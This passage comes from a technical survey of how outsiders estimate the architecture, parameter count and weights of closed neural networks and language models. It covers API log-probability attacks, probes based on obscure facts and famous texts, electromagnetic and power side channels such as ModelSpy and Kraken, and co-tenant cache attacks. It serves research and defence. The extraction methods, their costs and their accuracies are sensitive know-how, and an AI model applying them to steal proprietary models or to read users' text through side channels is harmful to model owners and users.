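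The same data can also identify a model. Two models of the same width almost always restrict their logits in different ways, so a full list of logits from one won't fit the other's restrictions. Finlayson and colleagues could even tell apart successive training checkpoints of Pythia-70M, a small open model. A customer could use this to notice when a provider changes the model behind an API.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. Removing log-probabilities alone would not have been enough, because an attacker can use logit bias to recover the logits without them, at about 3.7 requests per logit. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without logit bias. According to Ellis and colleagues, most commercial providers have now removed logit bias and return only the log-probability of the chosen token.

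### How NightVision manages with one log-probability per token

Without logit bias, an observer sees a token's log-probability only when the model happens to choose that token. NightVision therefore sends the same prompt up to a million times and records each returned token and its log-probability. It does this for 20,000 prompts and arranges the results in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each token.

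The table has many gaps because different prompts produce different tokens. NightVision repeatedly deletes the row or column with the highest share of gaps until no gaps are left. The remaining tokens are the **common set**, which the model produced at least once for every prompt left in the table.

The common set has to contain at least d tokens, because a matrix can't have a higher rank than its number of columns. For a width of 4,096, the model must give at least 4,096 different answers to each of at least 4,096 prompts. Ordinary prompts don't produce such variety, so Ellis and colleagues search for strings of five random characters, from emoji to Braille, after which no next token is clearly the most likely. They also raise the temperature to 2, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. In one of their examples, this reduced the combined probability of the 100 most likely tokens from 68%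 to 14%.

The resulting matrix is noisier than the one from logit bias, so its spectrum is a smooth curve with no sharp drop. NightVision bases its estimate on the bend in that curve, rounding up to a multiple of 128.

The average error in width was 23%, but 12 of the 32 estimates were within 10%. Estimates for MoE models were better, with an average error of 9%, while the worst estimates for dense models were off by between 49% and 64%. Ellis and colleagues suspect that they collected too few samples for the worst cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, even the maximum budget did not reveal all the dimensions.

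Running NightVision on a commercial API would cost a median of about $400,000 per model, assuming a price of $1 per million tokens. It needs between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens per model, with a median of about 4 × 10¹¹. Roughly three-quarters of those tokens belong to a system prompt, a standing instruction that Ellis and colleagues count again with every request. If a provider didn't charge for it, the cost would fall to about $90,000.

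The number of requests may be a bigger obstacle than the price. The median budget is about ten billion requests, which would take almost four months at 1,000 per second. A provider would probably notice a customer sending billions of five-character strings of Braille and emoji.

Ellis and colleagues estimate that NightVision needs 12 to 190 times as many requests as the logit-bias attack. However, they compared it with a slow version of that attack, which recovers one logit per request and covers the whole vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues needed fewer than 40 million requests to find the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, so NightVision probably needs closer to 250 times as many requests as the best logit-bias attack, or more. Attackers can still estimate the width without logit bias, but they need many more requests and the estimate is much less accurate.

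### Estimating size from obscure facts

Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes estimate a model's size from the obscure facts it can recall, without needing log-probabilities. The idea is that a model can't work out an obscure fact, such as the year a small museum opened, by reasoning, so it has to store the fact in its parameters. Earlier research suggests that each parameter can hold only about two to four bits of factual knowledge, so a model that can recall more of these facts probably has more parameters.

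Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty and used the 1,311 left after removing ambiguous ones. Each question's tier depends on the smallest of six reference models that answered it correctly. Many of the harder questions ask for founding years, or for a computer scientist's research area and one piece of their work. Another model marks the answers, and the overall score is the average accuracy across the seven tiers.

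Li calibrated the method on 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points to the score. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91).

The R² of 0.91 is high partly because the models span an enormous range of sizes, so it overstates how precisely the method can estimate a single model's size. Scores rise slowly with size, so an error of five points in a model's score changes the estimated size by a factor of two. The 90% prediction band extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction, which gives an estimate of one trillion parameters a range of about 310 billion to 3.2 trillion. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the true size.

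Small models keep getting better at general benchmarks, so these would be worse than Li's questions for estimating a model's size. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about two points a month for models of the same size, while scores on Li's questions did not change significantly over time.

Refusals are a serious problem for the method because it counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. On the fifth tier, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. If the two models are the same size and refusals explain the whole difference in score, then refusals changed the size estimate by a factor of more than 20. Li therefore treats estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. He also left some open models out of the calibration because they refused too often,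 so the prediction band probably understates the error for closed models that refuse as often.

A model will also score higher if its training included more text about the tested facts, and later fine-tuning can change how readily it recalls them. Estimates put two Llama models with 70 billion parameters at roughly four times their true size, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, at 18 billion.

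**Mixture-of-experts (MoE) designs** make it less difficult to estimate size from answers than from timing. Among the 41 MoE models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained only 41%. This makes sense if a model stores facts across all its experts, including those it doesn't use for a particular token.

The estimates also depend on how Li scores wrong answers. An earlier version subtracted points for them, and two outside readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, found that the estimates for the largest models were sensitive to the size of this penalty. They also found that the scoring did not match its description. Li has since removed the penalty. Adding one back can change the estimates for closed models by a factor of two or three, depending on the company, but it barely changes the fit to open models, so a good fit is not enough to show which scoring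 rule is right.

The largest estimates are the least certain because the calibration includes almost no models above one trillion parameters. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

### Estimating size from famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, by contrast, uses texts that almost every model has seen many times. It asks a model for the next word in passages from 37 works, including *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Larger models tend to remember more of the exact wording.

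For each work, the test uses 100 random positions and six lengths of preceding text, from 4 to 24 tokens. Each question has five phrasings and counts as correct if any of them gets the right answer. Including four obscure texts as a baseline, the test takes 123,000 requests and a few million tokens, which would cost a few dollars at $1 per million tokens. NightVision's median budget is around 100,000 times larger.

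The method combines all these accuracies into one number and fits a curve relating that number to size. On 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, the fit had an R² of 0.95. When the researcher left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size. This result is tighter than Li's, but it comes from far fewer models and includes no MoE models.

A separate test checks whether one model is consistently more accurate than another across the 37 works. If a closed model beats an open one, the closed model is taken to be larger. This inference was correct about 90% of the time for pairs of dense models.

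For MoE models, the paper gives only a lower bound, which is either half the estimate from the curve or the size of the largest dense model that the MoE model beat, whichever is higher. The bounds were valid for all 16 open MoE models, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true total, so no fixed multiplier would turn them into estimates.

The paper argues that an MoE model can't appear larger than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, but its own curve gave 302 billion parameters for WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176 billion. The bound was valid only because the method halves the curve's figure. A closed model could produce a larger error, which would make the bound too high.

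The method also assumes that all the models had similar exposure to the 37 texts. The paper supports this by showing that models largely agree on which texts are easiest to complete, but this agreement doesn't rule out differences in total exposure. A model trained twice as often on every famous book would produce the same ranking with higher accuracy.

Refusals should be less of a problem than with Li's questions, because the prompts ask for a single word and encourage a guess. They could still matter if a company trained its model not to reproduce books. The researcher had to exclude models whose step-by-step reasoning can't be switched off, since reasoning could improve the answers without the model being any larger.

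### Estimates from price and speed

The speed of a model's output limits how many active parameters it can have, because a chip has to read them from memory to generate each token. Suppose a service generates each customer's tokens one at a time, at 100 per second, and its chips can read 10 terabytes per second. They can then read at most 100 gigabytes per token. This allows 100 billion active parameters if each takes up one byte, or 200 billion if each takes up half a byte.

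An outsider usually doesn't know how many chips are used or how much memory each parameter takes up. Speculative decoding would also make the large model look smaller than it is, because it speeds up the output. Price adds further unknowns, such as the provider's profit margin.

The resulting uncertainty is a factor of two or more. Li describes it as smaller than his own method's uncertainty in one passage and comparable in another. He suggests combining the two approaches, which could help because their errors have different causes. However, the approaches don't measure quite the same thing. Speed depends mainly on active parameters, while factual recall is more closely related to total parameters. gpt-oss-120b has 23 times as many total parameters as active ones.

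### Where the estimates agree and conflict

Five closed models appear in both sets of published results from 2026:

| Model | Obscure facts: estimate | Obscure facts: 90% band | Famous texts: estimate | Famous texts: lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 503 billion–5.1 trillion | 866 billion | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion | 240 billion–2.5 trillion | 563 billion | 405 billion |
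| GPT-5.3 | 1.1 trillion | 330 billion–3.4 trillion | 435 billion | 217 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 334 billion–3.4 trillion | 163 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 677 billion–6.9 trillion | 122 billion | 111 billion |

The lower bounds are all below Li's estimates, so they don't contradict his figures. The two methods agree reasonably well on the Claude models, even though Li tested them with reasoning on and the famous-text method requires it to be off. The famous-text estimate for GPT-5.3 also falls within Li's band, but only just.

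The estimates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 are much harder to reconcile, differing by factors of about 7 and 18. GPT-4.1 is the largest of the five models in Li's estimates but the smallest in the estimates based on the famous texts. Estimates from price and speed might have helped to settle the question, but Li does not give them for these models.

The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 conflict in the other direction. Its score of 51.1% on Li's questions corresponds to only about 50 billion parameters on his calibration line, while the estimate from the famous texts is 572 billion. The most likely explanation is that the model declined to answer many of Li's questions.

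An MoE design could explain much of the gap for GPT-4.1. Among open MoE models, the estimate from famous texts was sometimes as low as a fifth of the true total. If GPT-4.1 were an MoE model with about 700 billion parameters, it would be at the bottom of Li's band, and the estimate from famous texts would be slightly less than a fifth of its size. Both methods would then have made unusually large errors in opposite directions. This is possible, but OpenAI has not published the parameter count that would confirm it.

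## What do power draw and electromagnetic emissions reveal?

An API customer gets one response time per request, which combines the work of every layer. An observer with a sensor near the hardware gets much more detail, because the chip's power draw and emissions rise and fall as the model moves from layer to layer. If the recording is good enough, the observer can count the layers without first estimating the width or calibrating for the hardware's speed.

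### Why computation shows up in power and radio signals

Each of a processor's billions of transistors moves a little electric charge when it switches on or off, so the processor draws more current when more of them are switching. The changing current produces a changing magnetic field around the wires, and some of the energy escapes as radio waves. An observer can measure the current with a resistor in the supply line, as Kocher, Jaffe and Jun did with smart cards, or pick up the magnetic field with a coil that doesn't touch the circuit.

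Eavesdroppers used electromagnetic emissions long before neural networks became valuable. Horváth and colleagues trace the practice to the Second World War and credit Wim van Eck with the first published warning that eavesdroppers could do this with equipment anyone can buy.

Different types of layer leave different patterns because they do different work. A large matrix multiplication keeps thousands of arithmetic units busy for a relatively long time. An activation function, which transforms each number separately, needs little arithmetic but still has to fetch every number from memory and write it back. A layer's size also affects the pattern, since a wider layer has more numbers to fetch and multiply.

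The power draw of a graphics processor (GPU) also drops sharply for a moment between these steps. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) explain that a GPU runs each step of a network as a separate small program, and all its cores have to finish one step before any can start the next. The drop occurs because cores that finish early sit idle. Maia and colleagues also found that the signal depends on the kind of operation and the amount of data, but hardly at all on the values being processed.

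### Reading one trace and correlating many

An observer can often learn the architecture from the shape of a single trace. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, lists the shapes from an attack on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture. Convolutions, which slide small filters across an image, gave repeated peaks. ReLU, a very simple activation function, gave sharp spikes, and softmax gave smooth curves. In simple models, the number of repetitions gives the number of layers, and the duration of each pattern helps estimate the layer's size. Counting is harder on parallel hardware such as FPGAs, according to the survey, presumably because the chip may run several operations at once and their patterns overlap.

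Weights have only a tiny effect on the trace, so an attacker has to guess their values and test the guesses against many traces. Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight w by an input x that the attacker knows, and that storing the result takes more power the more ones it has in binary. If the attacker thinks that w is either 3 or 5, they can work out what each guess predicts:

| Input x | 3x in binary | Number of ones | 5x in binary | Number of ones |
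|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2 | 101 | 2 |
| 3 | 1001 | 2 | 1111 | 4 |
| 5 | 1111 | 4 | 11001 | 3 |
| 7 | 10101 | 3 | 100011 | 3 |

If the power is highest when x is 5, the weight is probably 3, and if it is highest when x is 3, the weight is probably 5. Real traces are noisy and include the power drawn by everything else on the chip, so the attacker records thousands or even millions of them and keeps the guess whose predictions correlate best with the measurements. This technique is called correlation power analysis, a form of differential power analysis.

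An attacker can easily test all 256 possible values of an 8-bit weight, but they have to know the inputs and repeat the analysis for every weight, although they can often reuse the same traces. Reading the architecture from the shape of a trace doesn't require knowing the inputs or analyzing each weight.

### Microcontrollers

In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) used both techniques to reverse-engineer small networks on two microcontrollers, the simple processors found in household devices. They opened the chip's package to get a cleaner signal and recorded the emissions with a probe right next to the chip.

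One of their networks had three hidden layers with 6, 5 and 5 neurons. All 16 neurons were visible in a single trace, because each appeared as a series of multiplications followed by an activation function. The activation function's duration also helped to identify it. On the simpler chip, ReLU took about 6 microseconds on average, tanh 185, sigmoid 189 and softmax 814. The averages for tanh and sigmoid are too close to tell the two apart, but their durations varied with the input in different ways.

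The boundaries between layers were harder to see because neurons in every layer look alike. Batina and colleagues located the boundaries by checking which predictions each neuron's power draw correlated with. The power draw of a neuron in the first hidden layer should match predictions based on the network's inputs, while that of a neuron in the second should match predictions based on the first layer's outputs. They therefore had to recover weights as well to be sure of these networks' depth.

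The recovered weights were accurate to about two decimal places. Batina and colleagues point out that neural networks are easier targets than ciphers in one respect, because a slightly wrong weight is still useful, unlike a slightly wrong key. They also say that the effort grows only in proportion to the size of the network, but a model with eight billion parameters would still take far more work than a network of 16 neurons.

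### A language model on a Raspberry Pi

The layers of a transformer are much easier to count. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and a width of 2,048, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer. They held a magnetic probe against the underside of the circuit board, where the processor sits. At a coarse time scale, the trace shows one long block for prefill, followed by a shorter block for each further token. At a finer scale, the trace for a single token shows the initial lookup, 16 transformer layers in sequence, and a long final step in which the model scores every token in its vocabulary.

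An observer who can see this pattern knows the depth exactly, while NightVision's estimates from response times were off by about 50% on average. But the conditions were very favourable. Alhalawani and colleagues fixed the processor's speed and added software signals marking the start of each step, which they used to line up and label the traces. An attacker would not have these signals, though 16 similar blocks in a row should be recognisable without them.

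The same kind of trace could in principle also give the width, d. In a model with the proportions of Llama-3-8B, each layer has 13d² parameters, and the final step uses a matrix with Vd parameters, where V is the vocabulary size. If the processor spends the same time on every parameter, the final step takes V/(13d) times as long as one layer. For a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 128,256, this ratio is 4.8. An observer who knew V could measure the ratio and solve for d. The hardware's speed would cancel out because it affects both durations equally.

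The assumption of equal time per parameter can easily fail, though. On the Raspberry Pi, the final step used weights of about six bits each, while most other weights had about four. If running time depended on the number of bits, the final step would take 1.5 times as long as expected, and the estimated width would be a third too low.

Alhalawani and colleagues focused mainly on what users type and read. Their classifier was 97.2% accurate at identifying which of 50 medical and privacy-related words the model had just generated. In the final step, the processor works with a vector that depends on the text. This causes small differences in the traces, which are enough for the classifier to tell words apart after training on about 1,700 traces per word. A trace can therefore reveal a user's words as well as the architecture, though the words show up at a finer time scale.

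### Accelerator chips

Many devices run neural networks on accelerators, chips designed for this purpose. Accelerators do more in parallel than a microcontroller, which should make individual steps harder to separate. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless reports extracting the configuration of every layer from Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for cameras and similar devices. This configuration includes each layer's type, number of nodes and activation function. For convolutional layers, it also includes the number and size of the filters, how far they move at each step, and how much padding surrounds the image. The researchers told Google about the vulnerability, according to NC State, where they worked.

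Designers can use FPGAs to build an accelerator for one particular network. In a dataflow design, each layer can have its own circuitry, and data stream from one layer's circuitry to the next. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for recovering how the designer configured such a chip. That configuration may be as valuable as the network's architecture to a company that sells optimised hardware.

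### Listening to a GPU's power cable

Larger networks usually run on GPUs. Maia and colleagues placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable. A GPU draws far more current than a microcontroller, so a cheap sensor can pick up its signal, and the attacker doesn't have to open the chip.

The attacker submits a batch of inputs and records the magnetic signal while the GPU processes them. The inputs can have any content, but the attacker has to know their dimensions, such as image resolution. The batch also has to be large enough to keep many of the GPU's cores busy. Maia and colleagues recommend 64 to 96 images for typical image networks.

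They then reconstruct the network in two stages. A neural network trained on traces from known models labels each moment of the signal with the operation that was running, which gives the order and types of the layers. Other networks estimate each layer's settings separately. These estimates can contradict each other, for example if one layer seems to output 250 numbers and the next to accept 256. Maia and colleagues therefore look for the whole numbers that best fit all the estimates while making neighbouring layers compatible.

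They report that this recovers the complete structure of well-known image networks, including ResNet-101, which has 101 layers. It can also reconstruct networks with random designs, unlike a classifier that picks from a list. The attacker needs access to a similar GPU to collect training data, and gets the best results with the same model of GPU and the same software as the target. The attacker also needs to place a sensor next to a cable that is normally inside the computer's case.

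### How ModelSpy reads a GPU from across the room

Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, removed the need to open the case. Their system, ModelSpy, uses an antenna and a software-defined radio that both fit in a backpack. A software-defined radio is a receiver that passes the raw signal to a computer for processing.

A GPU constantly emits radio waves from components such as its voltage regulators and the clock that times its memory. Xiao and colleagues found that these waves get stronger and weaker as the GPU's memory activity changes. An AM radio station transmits sound in the same way, by varying the strength of a steady carrier wave. In simplified form,

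received signal = carrier wave × activity of the neural network

A layer that reads a lot of data from memory emits a stronger or weaker radio signal than one that mostly does arithmetic. Xiao and colleagues compared this signal with the GPU's record of its memory activity. The two rose and fell together at the transitions between layers, although the fine details differed.

The carrier waves span a wide range of frequencies. The memory clocks of the five GPUs in the study all run above 6 GHz, beyond the receiver's range, but the receiver could detect the same pattern anywhere between 5 and 6 GHz. The researchers listened at 5 GHz, just below the band that nearby Wi-Fi uses.

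To learn what each layer looks like, a neural network needs training examples in which every moment has a label. These are laborious to make from radio recordings, because the receiver doesn't know what the GPU is doing at any given time. Nvidia's profiling software, by contrast, can record memory activity and the current layer together. Xiao and colleagues therefore first trained their network on a large set of memory traces from their own computers and then fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of radio recordings. The total of 141,000 inference runs in their paper consists mostly of memory traces:

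| Purpose | Signal | Architectures | Inference runs on five GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Memory activity | 2,300 | 115,000 |
| Fine-tuning | Radio emissions | 260 | 13,000 |
| Testing | Radio emissions | 260 | 13,000 |

Without pre-training on the memory traces, accuracy in identifying layer types fell from 97.6% to 92.5%, so the radio recordings worked fairly well on their own.

In an attack, ModelSpy records the radio signal for about an eighth of a second on average, which covers one run of the target network on a batch of images. It removes isolated spikes and averages the eight million samples per second down to 10,000. ModelSpy's own neural network then labels each of these samples with a layer type, using the whole recording as context. Separate estimators predict settings such as the filter size or the width for every sample in a layer, and ModelSpy keeps the most common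 prediction for each setting.

### What the 97.6% and 94.0% mean

ModelSpy labelled 97.6% of the time steps correctly, averaged over all five GPUs, with the antenna one metre away. A high score doesn't guarantee that the list of layers is right, because long layers fill many time steps and short ones very few. If ModelSpy missed a layer that took 1% of the running time, its score would drop by only one percentage point. The least accurate categories included some very short layers, such as those that add two sets of numbers.

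Edit distance is a better measure for counting layers. It is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the predicted list of layers into the true one. Xiao and colleagues divide it by the length of the true list and report an average of 0.14. The test networks had about 15 layers on average, so this amounts to about two mistakes in a typical network.

The distance was lower for variants of AlexNet (0.05), VGG (0.08) and the language model BERT (0.09), and higher for ResNet-50 (0.15) and ResNet-101 (0.20). ResNet-101 has more than 300 steps if each convolution, normalisation and activation counts separately, and it runs in about a tenth of a second. At 10,000 samples per second, that is about three samples per step, so it isn't surprising that ModelSpy gets some steps wrong. Xiao and colleagues don't report how often the number of layers was exactly right.

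The 94.0% is the share of individual settings that ModelSpy estimated correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get all the settings of a 30-setting network right only about 16% of the time. A transformer is easier to recover because its layers normally all have the same width. An observer who sees 11 layers with a width of 768 and one with a width of 1,024 can safely assume that the odd one is a mistake. This comparison wouldn't reveal an error that ModelSpy made in every layer.

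Xiao and colleagues also tested four of the reconstructed networks by training them on a standard image task. The reconstructions' accuracy was within one percentage point of the originals'. This shows that they work about as well as the originals, but they may still differ in structure, because networks with somewhat different layers often reach similar accuracy.

They also compared ModelSpy with the method of Maia and colleagues on radio recordings. The older method labelled 87.1% of time steps correctly and had an average edit distance of 0.49, but it was designed for the much cleaner signal next to a power cable. The comparison supports the claim that ModelSpy copes better with noise, but it doesn't measure how well the older method works on the signal it was designed for.

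### Distance, walls and interference

Xiao and colleagues tested other conditions with one GPU, the RTX 3060 Ti, using 100 architectures for each:

| Condition | Time steps labelled correctly | Settings estimated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind a wooden wall | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Behind a glass wall | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Five metres away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
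| Seven metres away | 42.3% | not stated |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point one metre from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point two metres from the computer | 96.6% | 85.5% |

Walls made very little difference to the attack, but Xiao and colleagues put its range at about six metres. The strength of a radio wave in open space is inversely proportional to distance, so the signal should be only 29% weaker at seven metres than at five, yet accuracy fell by half. The signal was probably close to the level of the background noise by then, in which case a better antenna should extend the range. In a preliminary test with a dish antenna, the attack worked from more than ten metres.

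### Unfamiliar GPUs and software

An attacker may not know which GPU the target uses. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training ModelSpy on one GPU and using it on another. Averaging their results for each kind of pairing gives:

| Training and target GPU | Time steps labelled correctly | Settings estimated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| Different models, both from the RTX 30 series | 91.6% | 84.1% |
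| Different models, both from the RTX 40 series | 85.5% | 79.6% |
| One from each series | 70.5% | 67.7% |

(The text of the paper assigns the 91.6% to the 40 series and the 85.5% to the 30 series, but the full grid of results shows that it should be the other way round.)

Accuracy was lowest with training on an RTX 4060 Ti and testing on an RTX 3060 Ti, where 60.3% of time steps were labelled correctly. This figure may be less informative than it sounds, because convolutions take up much of the running time in many image networks, and a program that labelled every time step as a convolution could also score fairly high. Xiao and colleagues don't report what such a program would score.

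Software matters about as much as hardware. The study's two libraries, PyTorch and TensorFlow, carry out the same layer in different ways. After training only on PyTorch, ModelSpy labelled 97.1% of time steps correctly for PyTorch models but only 66.9% for TensorFlow models. Training on both raised TensorFlow accuracy to 95.0% without lowering PyTorch accuracy. An attacker can therefore handle more combinations of hardware and software by collecting more training data, as long as they can get hold of both. This would be hard if the target company has designed its own chips or serving software.

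### How far this carries over to large language models

ModelSpy can reconstruct networks that were not in its training data, not just identify a model from a list. But its test networks came from the same sources as its training networks. Some were variants of the same well-known families, and the others were random combinations of the same kinds of layer. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that ModelSpy has trouble with layers whose types or settings were not in the training data. A model with a new kind of attention would therefore be harder to reconstruct than the 260 test networks.

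The ModelSpy paper reports reconstruction results for only one language model, BERT, and even the larger version of BERT has only about 340 million parameters. The paper also shows recordings labelled "ChatGPT" and "Llama", in which the repeated layers seem to be visible, but it doesn't report how accurately ModelSpy reconstructs those models. The weights of the models behind ChatGPT are not public, and the paper doesn't explain what was running on the GPU in that recording.

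In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts that a token doesn't use don't affect the trace, so a better antenna wouldn't help an observer count them. The observer also couldn't easily tell whether two tokens had used the same expert or different ones, because all the experts in a layer normally have the same size and the signal hardly depends on the weights. For a model like gpt-oss-120b, a clean trace might reveal the depth, the width and the number of active parameters, but probably not that each layer has 128 experts.

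### Kraken and the weights of a GPU model

ModelSpy targets the architecture, while *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to recover weights from GPUs. Most of the paper covers an attack with a probe right next to the chip, and a shorter part describes what the researchers could pick up from up to a metre away.

The close-range target was a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer, running a two-layer image network. The computer's chip has exposed silicon, which is transparent to infrared light, so Horvath and colleagues photographed the chip in infrared to find its arithmetic units and placed the probe over one of them.

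Correlation power analysis recovered all 288 weights of the network's first layer. Earlier attacks on GPUs had predicted the power of a single thread, one of the many parallel strands of a computation. But a GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and several threads in a group use the same weight at the same moment with different inputs. The sum of these threads' predicted power matches the probe's measurements much better.

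This reduced the number of traces from millions to an average of 300,000 or 100,000 (the paper gives both figures). Each weight is also used in calculations at several times, and combining measurements from three of those times identified one weight after about 10,000 traces.

The attacker had to control the inputs as well as know them. The GPU adds up the products of four inputs and four weights before it stores the result, so the researchers isolated each weight by setting the other three inputs to zero. A user can't do this with a language model, because each token has a fixed vector.

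### What Kraken picked up from a metre away

For the long-range tests, Horvath and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU. They placed an antenna 25 cm away with the computer's glass panel removed, and 100 cm away with glass in between. They tuned the receiver to 2.565 GHz, the frequency of the GPU's core clock, because they expected emissions there to carry more information about the numbers in the calculation. The emissions from the GPU's memory were much stronger.

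The number of tokens was the clearest signal in the recordings, which showed the pass for each token, with a longer one at the start. Larger batches made each pass longer. Token count and batch size describe how someone is using the model. Horvath and colleagues did not try to recover the model's depth or width, and they assumed that the attacker already knew the architecture.

They then tested whether the signal depended on the weights. They compared traces recorded while one weight stayed fixed with traces recorded while it changed at random, and found a statistically significant difference with 300,000 traces. This kind of test can show that the signal contains information about a weight, but not that anyone could extract it.

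The GPU adds up eight products at a time, and the researchers made the extraction experiment much easier by assuming that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights. This left 5,106 plausible values for the last one. They recorded two million traces from a metre away and ranked the values by how well they fit the traces.

Horvath and colleagues did this for one weight in each of three matrices in the attention step. The true value ranked first in one case, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. Random guessing would rank it about 2,550th on average, so the signal clearly contained information about the weights. But they tested one weight at a time, in a model with more than a billion, and an attacker who didn't know the other seven weights would have to search up to 2⁴⁴ possibilities instead of 5,106. They describe the result as a proof of concept with limited practical use.

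Experiments conducted at a distance have had mixed results. Xiao and colleagues reconstructed most of an architecture from a recording that lasted a fraction of a second, while Horvath and colleagues needed two million recordings to narrow down a single number.

### Where the far field begins

Close to an emitter, in the near field, much of the electromagnetic energy stays around the source. The magnetic field of a small loop of current falls with the cube of the distance there, so it is 1,000 times weaker at 10 cm than at 1 cm. Maia and colleagues therefore had to place their sensor within millimetres of the cable. Further away, in the far field, the remaining signal is a radio wave, and doubling the distance only halves its strength.

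Horvath and colleagues use a standard formula for the boundary between these regions:

R = 2D²/λ

R is the distance from the source at which the far field begins, D is the largest dimension of the source, and λ is the wavelength. At ModelSpy's frequency of 5 GHz, the wavelength is the speed of light divided by five billion, which comes to 6 cm. If the emissions come from a chip 2 cm across,

R = 2 × (0.02 m)² / 0.06 m = 0.013 m, or 1.3 cm

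If they come from a circuit board 30 cm long,

R = 2 × (0.3 m)² / 0.06 m = 3 m

The board is 15 times longer than the chip, so its far-field boundary is 225 times further away. At ModelSpy's standard distance of one metre, the antenna is well into the far field of the chip, but only a third of the way to the far field of the board. At five metres, it is in the far field of both.

The 1.3 cm figure is also too low in practice. The far field additionally requires a distance much larger than the wavelength, so at 5 GHz it starts at least a few tens of centimetres away.

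Horvath and colleagues calculate a near-field boundary of about 1 cm for their RTX 4090, using the chip's size (2.5 cm) and a wavelength of 12 cm. They note that the radiation may not come from the chip. If a 30 cm board acts as the antenna, the boundary is about 1.5 metres, and all their long-range measurements would have been in the near field. The measurements would still be valid, but it would be a mistake to predict the signal at five or ten metres by assuming that its strength is inversely proportional to distance.

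## How close must an observer get, and would it work in a data centre?

In the power and radio experiments, the observer was at most a few metres from the chip, and sometimes right on top of it. An API customer can be on another continent. A co-tenant is in between, running a program on the same machine as the target model without being physically present. This is possible because cloud companies rent out shares of one machine to different customers, so the observer can rent one share while the model runs in another.

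### Five levels of access

Two recent attacks are designed for a co-tenant. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) reads a GPU's power draw and temperature from its built-in sensors. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) measures how long a machine takes to move data from one memory to another. Both attacks could usually identify which of a short list of known models was running. The table compares them with attacks from nearer and further away.

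| Position | What the observer needs | What researchers recovered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the exposed chip | The device itself, sometimes with its package open, and inputs that the observer knows or controls | The structure and weights of a network with 16 hidden neurons | Batina and colleagues |
| Probe on the exposed chip | As above | All 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network on a GPU | Horvath and colleagues |
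| Sensor inside the case | Access to the GPU's power cable, and a similar GPU for training | The structure of image networks, including one with 101 layers | Maia and colleagues |
| Antenna in the next room | A receiver within about six metres, and a similar GPU for training | The right layer type for 97.6% of time steps and 94.0% of layer settings, from one metre away | Xiao and colleagues |
| Program on the same machine | An ordinary user account, and earlier recordings of every candidate model | Which of 8 language models was running | Chaudhuri and colleagues |
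| Program on the same machine | As above | Which of 20 language models was running | Nazaraliyev and colleagues |
| Remote client | An API account, and calibration on similar hardware | Depth to within about 50% on average, given the true width | Ellis and colleagues |

The rows are ordered from nearest to furthest, which doesn't match the order of difficulty. Holding an antenna near a data-centre GPU requires getting into the building, while anyone with a credit card can rent a share of a cloud machine. The renter has to be on the same machine as the target, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite earlier research that found practical ways to do this on public clouds.

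Being closer doesn't always reveal more about the architecture either. Xiao and colleagues worked from outside the computer and reconstructed networks that were new to their system. The two programs in the table ran on the machine but could only select an architecture from a list.

### Caches, memory traffic and performance counters

Early same-machine attacks mostly used the cache, a small, fast memory that programs on one processor share. In a typical attack, the spy program fills part of the cache with its own data, waits briefly, and then times how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means another program has used that part of the cache and pushed the spy's data out.

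Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas applied this idea to neural networks in *Cache Telepathy* (2020). On an ordinary processor, a library routine that multiplies matrices block by block does most of a network's work. The spy watches when the processor runs different parts of that routine. This reveals how many multiplications there were and roughly how large the matrices were, which narrows the possible architectures to a short list. This is a form of reconstruction because it relies on how the routine works, not on earlier recordings of the target.

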